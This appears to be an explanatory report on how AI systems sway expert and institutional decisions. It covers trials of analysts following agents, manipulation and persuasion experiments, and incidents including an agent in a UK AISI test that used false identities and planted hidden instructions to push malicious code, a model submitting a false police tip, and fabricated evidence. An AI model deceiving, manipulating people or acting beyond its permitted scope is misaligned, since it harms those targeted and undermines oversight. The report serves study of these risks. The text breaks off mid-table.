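Some of the leans probably also cancelled out. If the coin settled each choice separately and every option pushed the estimate up or down by a similar amount, the four pushes would split two against two in 6 of the 16 possible combinations and all point the same way in only 2. The grants example, in which every lean favoured extension, is a harsher case than the trial. A real system's lean could fall anywhere between the two, but it will be much the same for every analyst who uses that system.

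### Whose reasons were they?

After the task, the analysts explained their choices in writing. Seventy-seven percent repeated their agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes in nearly the same words. Only 15% mentioned that the arguments came from an AI system. Analysts who followed their agent closely were about as confident in their conclusions as the others.

The Insider's headline also states that the analysts considered the decisions their own, but the evidence for this is weaker. In a questionnaire at the end, only 52% of those who answered said the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. The agents had influenced the recommendation only weakly, so many of the 52% may have been right. Leaving out a source also doesn't prove that someone has forgotten it, and TecnoAndroid notes that nobody knows whether the analysts deliberately presented the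 agent's reasons as their own.

The omission matters to an institution whatever caused it. A supervisor who reads the explanation sees an expert giving sound reasons for a method, and has no cause to ask whether the same software would have given another expert the same reasons.

### Speed, errors and who ran the test

The agents also appeared to help. Analysts who used one finished in a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90 for those who worked alone. Three of the 50 who used an agent made a serious error of method, compared with six of the 11 who worked alone.

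The 11 who worked without AI are a poor comparison group because they chose to do so and had less experience on average than the others, which could explain both their slower work and their errors. With so few people, two of them could move the group's error rate by 18 points. A fair test would also have randomized who got an agent at all. The figures on time and errors are compatible with either a large benefit from the agents or none.

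The main result doesn't share this weakness, since it compares analysts who all had agents, but it has other limits. The trial covered one task, one profession and one model, Claude Opus 4.8. Alizadeh and colleagues, whose two coding agents reacted differently to the same slanted instruction, conclude that findings about bias in one agent can't be carried over to another. The trial's researchers also deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences to measure an effect, and a model's ordinary habits may have less influence. And because the farms were fictional, the analysts knew nothing about them beyond what the task gave them, whereas a programme officer who has visited the neighbourhood groups can weigh the agent's argument against what they saw.

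Anthropic was testing its own product, and it is hard to say which way that might have biased the findings. A company gains little from reporting that its software steers experts without their noticing, but the same publication also reports faster work and fewer errors, and those claims rest on the weakest comparison in the trial. An outside team could repeat the experiment fairly cheaply with other suppliers' agents, which would be more informative than guessing about motives.

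### Is following a good argument a loss of judgement?

TecnoAndroid objects that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument does not in itself mean giving up one's intellectual independence. Both options were defensible, and the agents could not misstate the data. If a senior colleague had persuaded the analyst to measure harvest per unit of input, we would say she had listened and made up her mind. Her unaided choice might have been no better founded, since analysts often use the method they learned as students.

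The problem is that the arguments worked in both directions. Analysts adopted harvest per hectare when a coin toss assigned that argument to their agent, and very probably the same people would have adopted the other measure had the coin landed differently. Each analyst weighed a reason, but in most cases the coin toss, not the reason, determined which method the cooperative got. An analyst who had heard both cases could have compared them, and could still have picked either method.

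Human habits are also arbitrary, but they vary from person to person. The spread of estimates among the 73 immigration teams showed how much the answer depended on method. If fifty analysts shared one agent's habit, their estimates would fall in a narrow range and look like fifty independent confirmations. In a related point quoted by The Insider, Herdağdelen and colleagues say that if experts rely on agents without noticing, AI preferences that nobody chose could influence important policy decisions and directions of research.

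Reviewing a finished analysis is unlikely to reveal that the AI system behind it leaned one way. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, AI agents with opposing personas reached opposing conclusions from the same data. Yet 78% of their reports satisfied a majority of independent human experts, and a separate AI review of the methods passed 86% of the reports. Most of the reports had no clear fault for reviewers to find.

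The objection therefore holds when a single choice barely affects the result, or when the analyst knows that the agent is arguing one side, but not when the choice decides whether a programme survives and nobody who later relies on the analysis knows where the choice came from. The agents in the trial did not manipulate anyone in the ordinary sense, since they offered reasons that the analysts could check, although the researchers concealed that each agent had a side to argue. The decision still lacked integrity, because an influence that the analysts had not recognised helped to produce it. One sentence in the report stating that the agent proposed the method and naming the alternative would repair much of the damage.

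### When the agent's own choice is wrong

The objection also depends on the agent recommending something defensible, and the researchers designed the trial so that it always did. Without that constraint, models sometimes recommend a method that answers the wrong question. Zhang and Coston tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on one such mistake, which can occur when an agency's past decisions affected the outcomes in its records.

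Suppose a child-protection hotline has records of 100 children with similar histories. The agency opened a case for 90 of them and sent support to their families, and nine of those children were reported to the hotline again. It took no action on the other ten, and six of them were reported again. A program trained on all 100 records would estimate that a similar child has a 15% risk of being reported again. If the ten resemble the ninety, the risk without support is closer to 60%. The program's estimate is low because most of the children received support, and an official who trusts it may withhold support from the next such child. The usual remedy is to train the program only on children who received no support, or to give those children extra weight.

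Zhang and Coston asked the models to build such programs for child welfare, healthcare and employment, and varied how much guidance they gave. With no guidance, none of the six models they tested in August 2026 applied a remedy in the child-welfare or healthcare tasks. Five newer models did so in 23% of their child-welfare answers, 2% of their healthcare answers and 78% of their employment answers. When the request spelled out what to predict, what to assume and which procedure to use, nearly every answer was right.

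In 57% of the newer models' unguided child-welfare answers, the explanation mentioned that past decisions had affected the records, but the code did not account for this. Someone who read only the explanation would reasonably suppose that the model had dealt with the problem.

No human analysts took part, so it is unknown how many would have caught the mistake. But if analysts accept an agent's choice of outcome measure about as often as they did in Anthropic's trial, a mistaken default would reach many finished analyses. The fix that worked was stating the target and the assumptions in the request, which requires someone at the agency who already understands the problem.

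### Other professions

Software can also mislead experts in other fields. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professional readers of mammograms judged cases with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used it. The group is tiny, but the result fits automation bias, because the most skilled readers would lose the most accuracy by relying on the software where it was weak.

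The same article describes an older kind of influence that involves no AI. Researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated asking prices. The agents, who averaged seven to nine years in the job, let the asking price affect their valuations as much as undergraduates did. The students admitted this, but most of the agents denied it and credited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement. The analysts' silence about their sources therefore seems less specific to AI. Experience seems to help people explain their choices better without making them much better at noticing what influenced them.

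Advice can also do harm by leading people to answer when they would otherwise say they don't know. TecnoAndroid reports five experiments that Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome ran with Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro. The 3,132 participants answered hard questions and could say that they did not know. When an AI system offered a suggestion, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong, far fewer people said they did not know. Accuracy fell to about a third of the level without AI, while confidence almost doubled. Paying people for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

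Applying these findings to officials deciding claims, judges passing sentence or recruiters choosing shortlists is an inference, because none of the participants was doing such work. The findings could overstate or understate how far these professionals would follow a system that leans one way. Officials usually have less statistical training than the analysts in Anthropic's trial, and may have five minutes for a decision where the analysts had an hour. But officials know their own cases, may have to defend their decisions on appeal, and often work under rules that leave them only one defensible option.

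### Advice that moves people away from their first leaning

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether flattery entrenches what people already think. Their experiment had 1,500 participants and 30 decisions, which ranged from dividing money between investments to supporting a public policy. Each participant faced ten of the decisions. They read about a decision and said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without a chat, talk to an ordinary chatbot, or talk to one instructed to be more agreeable.

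The ordinary chatbot flattered users, giving 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Yet people who talked to it ended up 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of spread) closer together than people who decided alone. Differences narrowed significantly in ten of the 30 decisions and widened significantly in only one. The more agreeable chatbot removed most of the narrowing, so flattery had an effect, but even that version left people no further apart than those who had no chat. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that the chatbot would drive people apart.

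The narrowing of views counts against the worry that nine councillors who each consult a flattering system in private will arrive at the meeting further apart. It is weaker evidence against the worry about leans, because people who moved away from their first view may have moved towards the chatbot's. Better information explains part of the change, since accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a right answer. But people's confidence also rose on matters of preference, where there is no right answer to check against. Participants may have been learning facts they had overlooked or drifting towards the chatbot's view, and the narrowing would look similar either way. If a council's members all consulted the same system, they would argue less, and the chair couldn't easily tell whether they were better informed or had adopted the system's view.

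### Advice that changed nothing

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found no effect on behaviour. About a quarter of their 572 participants served as human advisers. The others entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize to give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with a human adviser, and some with nobody.

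People rated the chatbot as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. It also affirmed what they planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. But the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. There could still be a real effect, because the margin of error for the gap between chatbot and no advice includes anything from a fall of about £10, a third of the donation, to a rise of £1.

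Two features of the experiment explain why its answer can differ so much from Anthropic's. First, nobody had told the chatbot to favour an amount, so it did not consistently push people in one direction. Second, the participants were deciding what to do with their own money. Most people know roughly how generous they want to be, and a donor has to enter the figure herself, whereas an analyst who has asked an agent to do the statistics must interrupt the work to choose a different method. An official working through a queue of drafted recommendations is more like the analyst.

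Testing a system before using it can give a misleading measure of its lean. When Maier and colleagues put the donation question to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation with real people, when it named a figure, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost exactly the same as the human advisers. The model had adapted to the people it was talking to, so a test that questioned it alone would have predicted far more generous advice than people received.

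## How far can AI systems built to manipulate change what people decide?

The agents in Anthropic's trial had to argue honestly, and the chatbot in the donation experiment had no side to argue. A supplier selling a product or an applicant seeking a grant might use an AI system that is neither honest nor neutral. Researchers have therefore given chatbots a conclusion to push, sometimes with permission to exploit people's weaknesses, and measured how far people moved toward it.

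### A slanted chatbot against a slanted text

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes the largest of these experiments. Each of the 10,101 participants, from the United States, the United Kingdom and India, was given a question about public policy, finance or health. On policy, for example, some Americans said how far they agreed that the federal government should stop funding public broadcasters. In finance, people divided an imaginary $1,000 (or its local equivalent) between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but leaves many users groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

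About a third of the participants then turned over information cards. The rest discussed the question with DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The researchers had secretly assigned the model a side. In one condition they also told it to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. In the other they gave it only the side and told it not to invent facts or deceive anyone.

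The cards were one-sided too, so the experiment doesn't show how a chatbot affects someone who would otherwise have seen no slanted material. It measures how much conversation adds to a slanted text, which is roughly the difference between a biased briefing and a biased assistant that the reader can question. The table gives shares calculated from the study's counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who at first leaned against the side that the cards or the chatbot argued for.

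| Outcome | One-sided cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: gave part of a bonus to a campaign group | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides on the better fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked a bonus on their own plan | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides on the better supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
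| Health: gave up part of a bonus for a trial pack | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health, but this ranking depends partly on the cards it was compared with. Among people who were neutral or already leaned in the intended direction, the chatbot told to manipulate strengthened the leaning of 56% in policy (47% for the cards), 49% in finance (17%) and 59% in health (58%). The finance cards, written as analysts' opinions, were weak, while the health cards, written as customer reviews, worked about as well as the chatbot. Participants also found the health chatbot repetitive, and the researchers suspect that the model's caution about medical topics kept it close to its script.

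Results from India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the American and British results were often similar. On policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen an existing view and more likely to sign up for something or pay. These comparisons combine people who read cards with people who used the chatbot, so they show that willingness to act varies by country but do not show where the chatbot made the most difference.

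### Trying harder did not work much better

The researchers used another language model to search the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt, pressure to conform and attacks on outsiders. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8% when they contained only the hidden goal.

The chatbot told to manipulate made more than three times as many manipulative attempts as the other chatbot but was hardly more effective. On policy, none of the four outcomes (changing sides, strengthening a view, signing a petition, donating) differed significantly between the two. Across all three subjects, the instruction to manipulate produced a significantly stronger result in three of twelve comparisons, two of them in health. People changed their beliefs less often in conversations that contained appeals to fear or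 guilt, and more often in those that maligned a group or cast doubt on institutions. These are only correlations, and the model could have appealed to guilt because someone was already resisting. In its own summary, Google DeepMind (2026) says only that certain tactics may be more likely to lead to harm.

One explanation is that a hidden goal produces most of the effect, because it determines which arguments a person hears. Another is that the tactics were counted inaccurately. The model that counted them was right on 95% of clear cases but matched human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to be difficult. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations with real participants, so nobody knows which ones made the manipulative chatbot more effective on health. They also counted any change of mind as a success, even when it followed from a good reason.

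An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary problems with four possible answers, one good and three bad. Someone shopping for a fitness tracker within a budget could pick a suitable one, a suspiciously cheap one sold only by pre-order, one that cost too much, or one with subscription fees that would break the budget later. Other problems involved a quarrel with a friend, low self-esteem or criticism at work. Participants rated the options, talked to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

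Some participants got a neutral chatbot. Others got one with a secret scoring rule that gave it 100 points for steering the person to a particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option and none for the good one. A third group got a chatbot with the same rule and a list of psychological tactics. All three chatbots had the participant's personality profile.

In the shopping problems, people moved to a bad option in 61% of decisions with the secretly scored chatbot, 60% with the version that also had the tactics, and 28% with the neutral one. (The abstract gives 62.3% for the secretly scored chatbot and 35.8% for the neutral one, but the reported effect size fits the figures in the results.) In the emotional problems, the rates were 42%, 42% and 13%. The differences from the neutral chatbot were between 0.64 and 0.68 on Cohen's *h*, a measure of the distance between two percentages, where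 0.5 is conventionally medium and 0.8 large. These rates include switches from one bad option to another, so they overstate how many people abandoned a good choice. People moved to the best option in 32% of shopping decisions with the neutral chatbot, against about 5% with the other two.

The list of tactics mainly made shoppers more suspicious of the chatbot. Among shoppers whose chatbot had the list, 29% volunteered a suspicion about its motives, compared with 13% of those whose chatbot had only the scoring rule. More may have been suspicious, since nobody asked them directly. The tactics did move shoppers' ratings of the options somewhat further. But a filter that searches for guilt trips and invented deadlines would have passed more than nine in ten replies from DeepMind's chatbot with a hidden goal, and that chatbot moved policy opinions about as far as the openly manipulative one.

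### Winning by volume

Language models can also persuade people without any of these tactics. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested six models from four companies against human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat of about 14 minutes with a person or a model, without being told which.

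The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat on a neutral subject. The models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. The debaters had picked the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a £1,000 prize. Later, 43 of them trained for eight hours with a tool that showed what the model would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by one point, which could be chance.

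The models normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the models lost their advantage and did exactly as well as the debaters. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12, and across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims moved opinions more. False claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones, and participants' feeling that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false.

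It is unclear whether this is manipulation. The models gave reasons that a reader could in principle weigh one by one, but checking 37 claims at two minutes each would take 74 minutes, five times as long as the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell whether people were moved by the particular arguments that suited them or took the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. If the number persuaded them, a chatbot can exploit a weakness in judgement while saying only true things. A council that limits every petitioner to one page may already have a partial defence, though nobody has tested that rule against an AI system.

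### Opinions, imaginary choices and money

Most of these results concern what people said they thought. The contest with the debaters and the first one with the canvassers measured opinions. Sabour and colleagues measured ratings of imaginary options, on which participants spent no money. The products were unbranded, so people had little information about them beyond a short description and what the chatbot said. Akbulut and colleagues also measured actions. Participants could sign a petition, ask to consult an adviser, or put up a bonus of a few dollars or less that they believed was at stake, although the campaign groups, funds and supplements were invented.

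In the policy experiments, the effect shrank as the outcome required a greater commitment from participants. Compared with the cards, the chatbots raised the share who changed sides by 14 to 18 percentage points, the share who would sign a petition by 5 to 7, and the share who donated by about 3, which could be chance. The chatbots had a significant effect on what participants did with money only in finance, where participants staked the bonus on whatever plan they had settled on, which shows confidence in the plan more than obedience to the chatbot.

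Hackenburg and colleagues found no such shrinkage when they used real money. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7p and the model increased it by 21p.

The two studies may conflict because participants were asked for money in different ways. The policy chatbots argued about the policy, and the researchers asked for a donation afterwards, whereas Claude argued for the donation itself. Someone who wants a city to approve an invoice will presumably argue for approving it, so the Claude result may be the better guide to an attack, although a pound is far less than a procurement budget.

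Most of the influence fades with time. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants. Among those who answered again, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. When participants were given a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the fundraising chats, the chats had no remaining effect on donations. This is somewhat reassuring for a council that debates a policy for a year before voting, but it doesn't help when an officer signs a contract on the afternoon of the conversation.

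### From volunteers to officials

The participants all decided alone, and none was deciding on behalf of an institution. Officials have protections that the volunteers lacked, including colleagues. Suppose nine councillors vote independently and each has a 40% chance of supporting a proposal. It passes 27% of the time. If a chatbot talks to one councillor and raises her chance of support to 50%, the proposal passes 29% of the time, so her colleagues' votes greatly limit the chatbot's effect. If the chatbot talks to all nine and raises each one's chance to 50%, the proposal passes 50% of the time. Colleagues therefore protect a council only as long as most of them have not talked to the same chatbot.

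Rules help limit manipulation where they leave little to opinion, as the efficiency threshold perhaps did in Anthropic's trial. An officer who has come to like the football league still can't pay it a grant if its accounts are two years late. Officers are easier to influence on matters of discretion, such as which applicant to call first or whether a late form counts.

Records help if somebody reads them. A colleague who opens the grant file can see that the same stranger has written eleven times, but a conversation in an assistant's chat window may leave nothing in the file.

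Officials also know their subject, but that probably gives them only limited protection. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the models outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. Officials can also refuse to talk. The study's volunteers had signed up for a conversation and were paid to have it, while an outsider has to get 14 minutes of a busy person's attention. A chatbot's advantage may also be smaller over people the official already trusts, since the human persuaders in the study were all strangers.

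Other differences favour the attacker. Most of the experiments measured the effect of a single conversation, whereas an assistant supplied to a city hall may talk to the same official every day for years. It is unknown whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, strengthen it or create resistance, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions for further research. The attacker also has more to gain. A ten-year contract would justify spending a month studying one person, whereas a £1 donation would not.

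Averages may mislead here as well, because a fraudster needs to persuade only one official, not the typical one. If one finance officer in 50 would approve a false invoice after a conversation like these, an AI agent that approaches 200 offices has a 98% chance of finding at least one. Warning officials that the sender is an AI system may not help much, because earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that such labels did not make messages less persuasive.

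Ethics rules also limit what researchers can try on people. Sabour and colleagues screened out anyone with a reported physical or mental illness and used only invented problems. Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes small and explained the deception to everyone afterwards. They gave the model harsher instructions only with simulated participants. A real attacker could look for officials who are ill, frightened or in debt, and would have no reason to reveal the deception afterwards.

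## Has AI influence already distorted the decisions of real institutions?

AI output has already reached police advice, a government review and a tip line for unsolved murders. It is much harder to tell whether it changed any decisions, because nobody can rerun a decision without the AI system. Official documents or established news outlets describe six cases from 2025 and 2026. Nobody has shown that the outcome of any of these cases would have been different without AI, although in one, something a chatbot made up became part of the evidence for a ban.

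### A football match that never took place

Birmingham's safety advisory group, a panel that considers the risks of large public events, barred Maccabi Tel Aviv fans from their club's match at Aston Villa on 6 November 2025. West Midlands Police had classified the match as high risk and recommended allocating no tickets to away fans. The police's advice to the panel mentioned an earlier game between Maccabi and West Ham that Microsoft Copilot, an AI chatbot, had made up, according to Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

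The police included the false fixture in their evidence to the panel that made the decision. Panel members had little reason to doubt a fixture that the police cited, and nobody in the force had looked it up.

The decision was unusually controversial, and even the prime minister called it wrong. According to a House of Commons committee report, the force commissioned a peer review from the national football policing unit, and the Home Office then asked the police inspectorate to examine the intelligence. In January 2026, two months after the match, the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the error came from a Google search. He later corrected himself in a letter, which PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament* quotes. He had learned that Copilot, a chatbot, had supplied some of the evidence only when the force was preparing its response to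 the inspectorate. The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026) reports that the home secretary said she had lost confidence in him.

Copilot probably did not cause the ban. The inspectorate found eight inaccuracies in the police advice, and Al-Monitor attributes only one, an invented West Ham match, to AI. The force had also greatly exaggerated the disorder around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in 2024 and overstated how many Dutch police officers were deployed. Those exaggerations would have supported a ban even without the invented match. *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* (Jacques, 2026) reports the chief inspector's conclusion that the force had read new information as support for what it already believed. That conclusion came in an early update, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory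 groups*, which drew on about 200 documents.

Confirmation bias can turn random errors into slanted evidence. Suppose a chatbot invents ten items about a club, five that make its fans look dangerous and five that make them look harmless. An officer who expects trouble accepts four of the alarming items but only one of the reassuring ones. The file now contains four false alarming items and one false reassuring one, although the chatbot's errors were evenly balanced.

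### An invented court quotation

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review whether the Targeted Compliance Framework, an IT system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations, was legally and operationally sound. SightsIn Plus' *Deloitte to refund Australian government over AI errors* reports that the seven-month review was priced at A$440,000.

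Deloitte's report, published in July 2025, cited academic papers that do not exist and included a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment. Paoli (2025), in *Fortune*, describes the errors as allegedly AI-generated and reports that Deloitte agreed to a partial refund.

Christopher Rudge, who researches welfare law at the University of Sydney, spotted the errors. In emails released by the department, DEWR, a journalist following up a tip from a welfare academic asked about works that the report credited to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, including a study of Centrelink, the Australian welfare agency. The *Australian Financial Review* published the story in August. On 14 October, more than three months after the report's date, Deloitte (2025) apologised in a letter to the head of the department.

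No one has established that the department kept, changed or dropped any penalty because of the invented sources. The report's conclusions could even be right, since a consultant might have reached them honestly and then used an AI system to fill in the footnotes. But readers who want to know whether an automated penalty is lawful rely on what courts have said about it, and they can't rely on an invented quotation. The department had commissioned the review to find out whether the automated system that issues the penalties worked properly, so an unreliable report also left it less able to notice faults in that system.

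Both this case and the football ban began with errors that, as far as anyone knows, served nobody's purpose and showed no lean.

### Reports written for chatbots to read

Outsiders can also place material where an institution's AI system will find it. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website with anonymous authors, published more than 100 articles in its first month, according to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*. Many of the articles answer questions worded the way a person would type them into a chatbot, such as whether the Israeli military is the world's most moral army. The Hanover Institute also accuses the leading chatbots of measurable bias against racial, ethnic and religious groups in *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026).

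That article is public partly because American law requires people who work for foreign governments to file their materials with the Justice Department. According to Arab News, summarising a Politico investigation, a company called Piro distributes the articles for the advertising group Havas, which acts for the Israeli government's advertising agency. More than a dozen of the articles belonged to a $100,000 campaign. Filings for an earlier Israeli campaign, worth $46.5 million, stated the aim more openly, promising favourable "GPT framing results".

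Politico asked ChatGPT and Perplexity neutral questions about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism, and both cited Hanover articles. This shows that the chatbots can find and cite the articles, but not that the articles change their answers. Testing that would require asking the same questions many times with the Hanover pages available and again with them blocked, then comparing the answers. No government, court or company is known to have relied on one of these answers.

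Responsible Statecraft reports that an investigation by the news outlet Drop Site found that several chatbots, especially Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini, had been successfully trained on websites from the earlier campaign. Outsiders can rarely verify this because suppliers seldom publish their training data. If this is true, it matters more than the citations, because a model can repeat an argument it absorbed in training without naming a source, leaving a suspicious official no link to check. Responsible Statecraft also ran 12 Hanover articles through AI-detection software, which flagged 11 as AI-written with high confidence and one with moderate confidence. Such detectors make mistakes, but the result fits 404 Media's description of AI-written essays for AI readers.

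Piro denies deceiving anyone. Its co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, told Politico that it places accurate, sourced information in the public record and has disclosed who pays. The website does carry that disclosure, so an official who visits it can discount what she reads, but one who asks a chatbot may see only an institute's name among several sources. Whether this counts as open advocacy or hidden influence depends largely on whether the chatbot's answer includes the disclosure. Responsible Statecraft notes that chatbots frequently cite the earlier websites without mentioning that the Israeli government paid for them.

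### False identities at a software project

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving the person who approved changes to it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given the agent a hacking exercise and let it use the internet, but nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposed change in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to accept the code. The agent also sent people messages and files to persuade them, or their AI coding tools,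 to run harmful code, and it planted hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them. One member of the public was suspicious of a file and opened it in an isolated environment.

A software project is a small institution with its own approval rule, and the agent attacked the approval stage. It used false identities to try to make one sender look like several independent supporters, which is attempted manipulation by any reasonable definition.

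AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Two of the actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21% of that model's runs. That percentage is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would behave this way, because the runs were not independent. One agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

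The conditions were also unusual. AISI had switched off the suppliers' filters against hacking, and a mistake in the instructions led the agent in some runs to believe it could not solve the task legitimately. In other runs it misbehaved even though it had what it needed. AISI can't yet say whether the agent understood that the people were real, according to its technical report, which Willison quotes on his weblog. An agent that mistook the maintainer for part of the exercise would have been just as dangerous to the project, but developers would need a different remedy.

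AISI discovered all this when its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It has asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for an independent review. Until that review is finished, the main account of the incident comes from AISI, which ran the test that went wrong.

### A false tip and twenty visa applications

Anthropic has reported milder incidents from its own tests. On 18 July 2026, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and performing them on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched "the description". Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the model's instructions barred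 it from creating accounts or submitting anything destructive but did not mention forms.

The police never acted on Claude's false tip, because the site had marked it as spam. They found it in their records only after Anthropic told them where to look, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Anthropic had discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it happened, and notified the police nine days later. The department called the delay "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. It is unclear why the site marked the tip as spam. If it had gone through, investigators could have spent days on a witness who did not exist, or on an innocent person who fitted the description.

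Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates one application to May 2026 and the other 19 to August 2026, while PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates those 19 to August 2025. Both report that officials processed none of them.

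Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that the cases had minimal effect in the real world. Anthropic told CBS News, in a statement quoted by PJ Media, that the model was producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. That is plausible, since the test gave the model nothing to gain from a murder inquiry. These incidents therefore count as errors, although they came from an outside AI system that approached the institution. But only Anthropic observed its model's behaviour, and an investigator reading the tip could not have told a stray test from a deliberate lie.

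### A minister run by an agency under investigation

In Albania, the worry is about the people who operate the AI system. According to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), Prime Minister Edi Rama named an AI assistant called Diella minister for public procurement on 11 September 2025 and gave it the job of assessing each bid for a public contract objectively. Rama promised that tenders would be free of corruption. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), a state body, developed Diella and oversees it.

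Prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the agency behind Albania's AI minister, Diella, of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The Albanian Mechanism's *How to Spend €10 Million on Cookies and Chocolate* reports that prosecutors describe a scheme to fix the winners of AKSHI's own tenders in advance. The accusations do not involve Diella. The case grew out of police reports on smuggling, drugs and a kidnapping that began in 2023, before Diella first appeared as a chatbot in January 2025. Himara.gr's *Arrest of Albania's AI Minister for Corruption?* traces a widely shared story that prosecutors had arrested Diella for taking a bribe of 14 bitcoin to satire on a Croatian website.

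The Diella case so far shows a risk but no distorted decision, as there is no evidence that it has decided a tender. In August 2026, IntelliNews still described Diella's work on tenders as something Rama had said would happen eventually. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW that there was no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker.

An AI minister may leave the power to cheat with whoever configures it. An Alfapress report on *New York Times* coverage of Diella, Albania's AI minister, raises the question of whether its developers could program it to ignore some evidence of corruption. Dr Hoxhaj, an expert quoted in the report, replies that only time will tell and points out that the government has not interfered with the investigation. A dishonest operator could rig just a few decisions. If Diella assessed 100 tenders and treated only the two most valuable unfairly, an auditor who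 rechecked ten at random would miss both about 81% of the time.

### Why errors dominate the known cases

Three of the six cases were errors. Only one shows a clear attempt to manipulate a person, and that attempt failed. The Hanover case is disputed, and nobody has shown that the AI system in the Albanian case influenced anything.

| Case | Error or manipulation | Effect on a decision | What exposed it |
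|---|---|---|---|
| Football ban, Birmingham | Error | Unproved; other false evidence supported the ban | Reviews after a political row |
| Deloitte's report, Australia | Error, allegedly from AI | Unproved | An academic who knew the literature |
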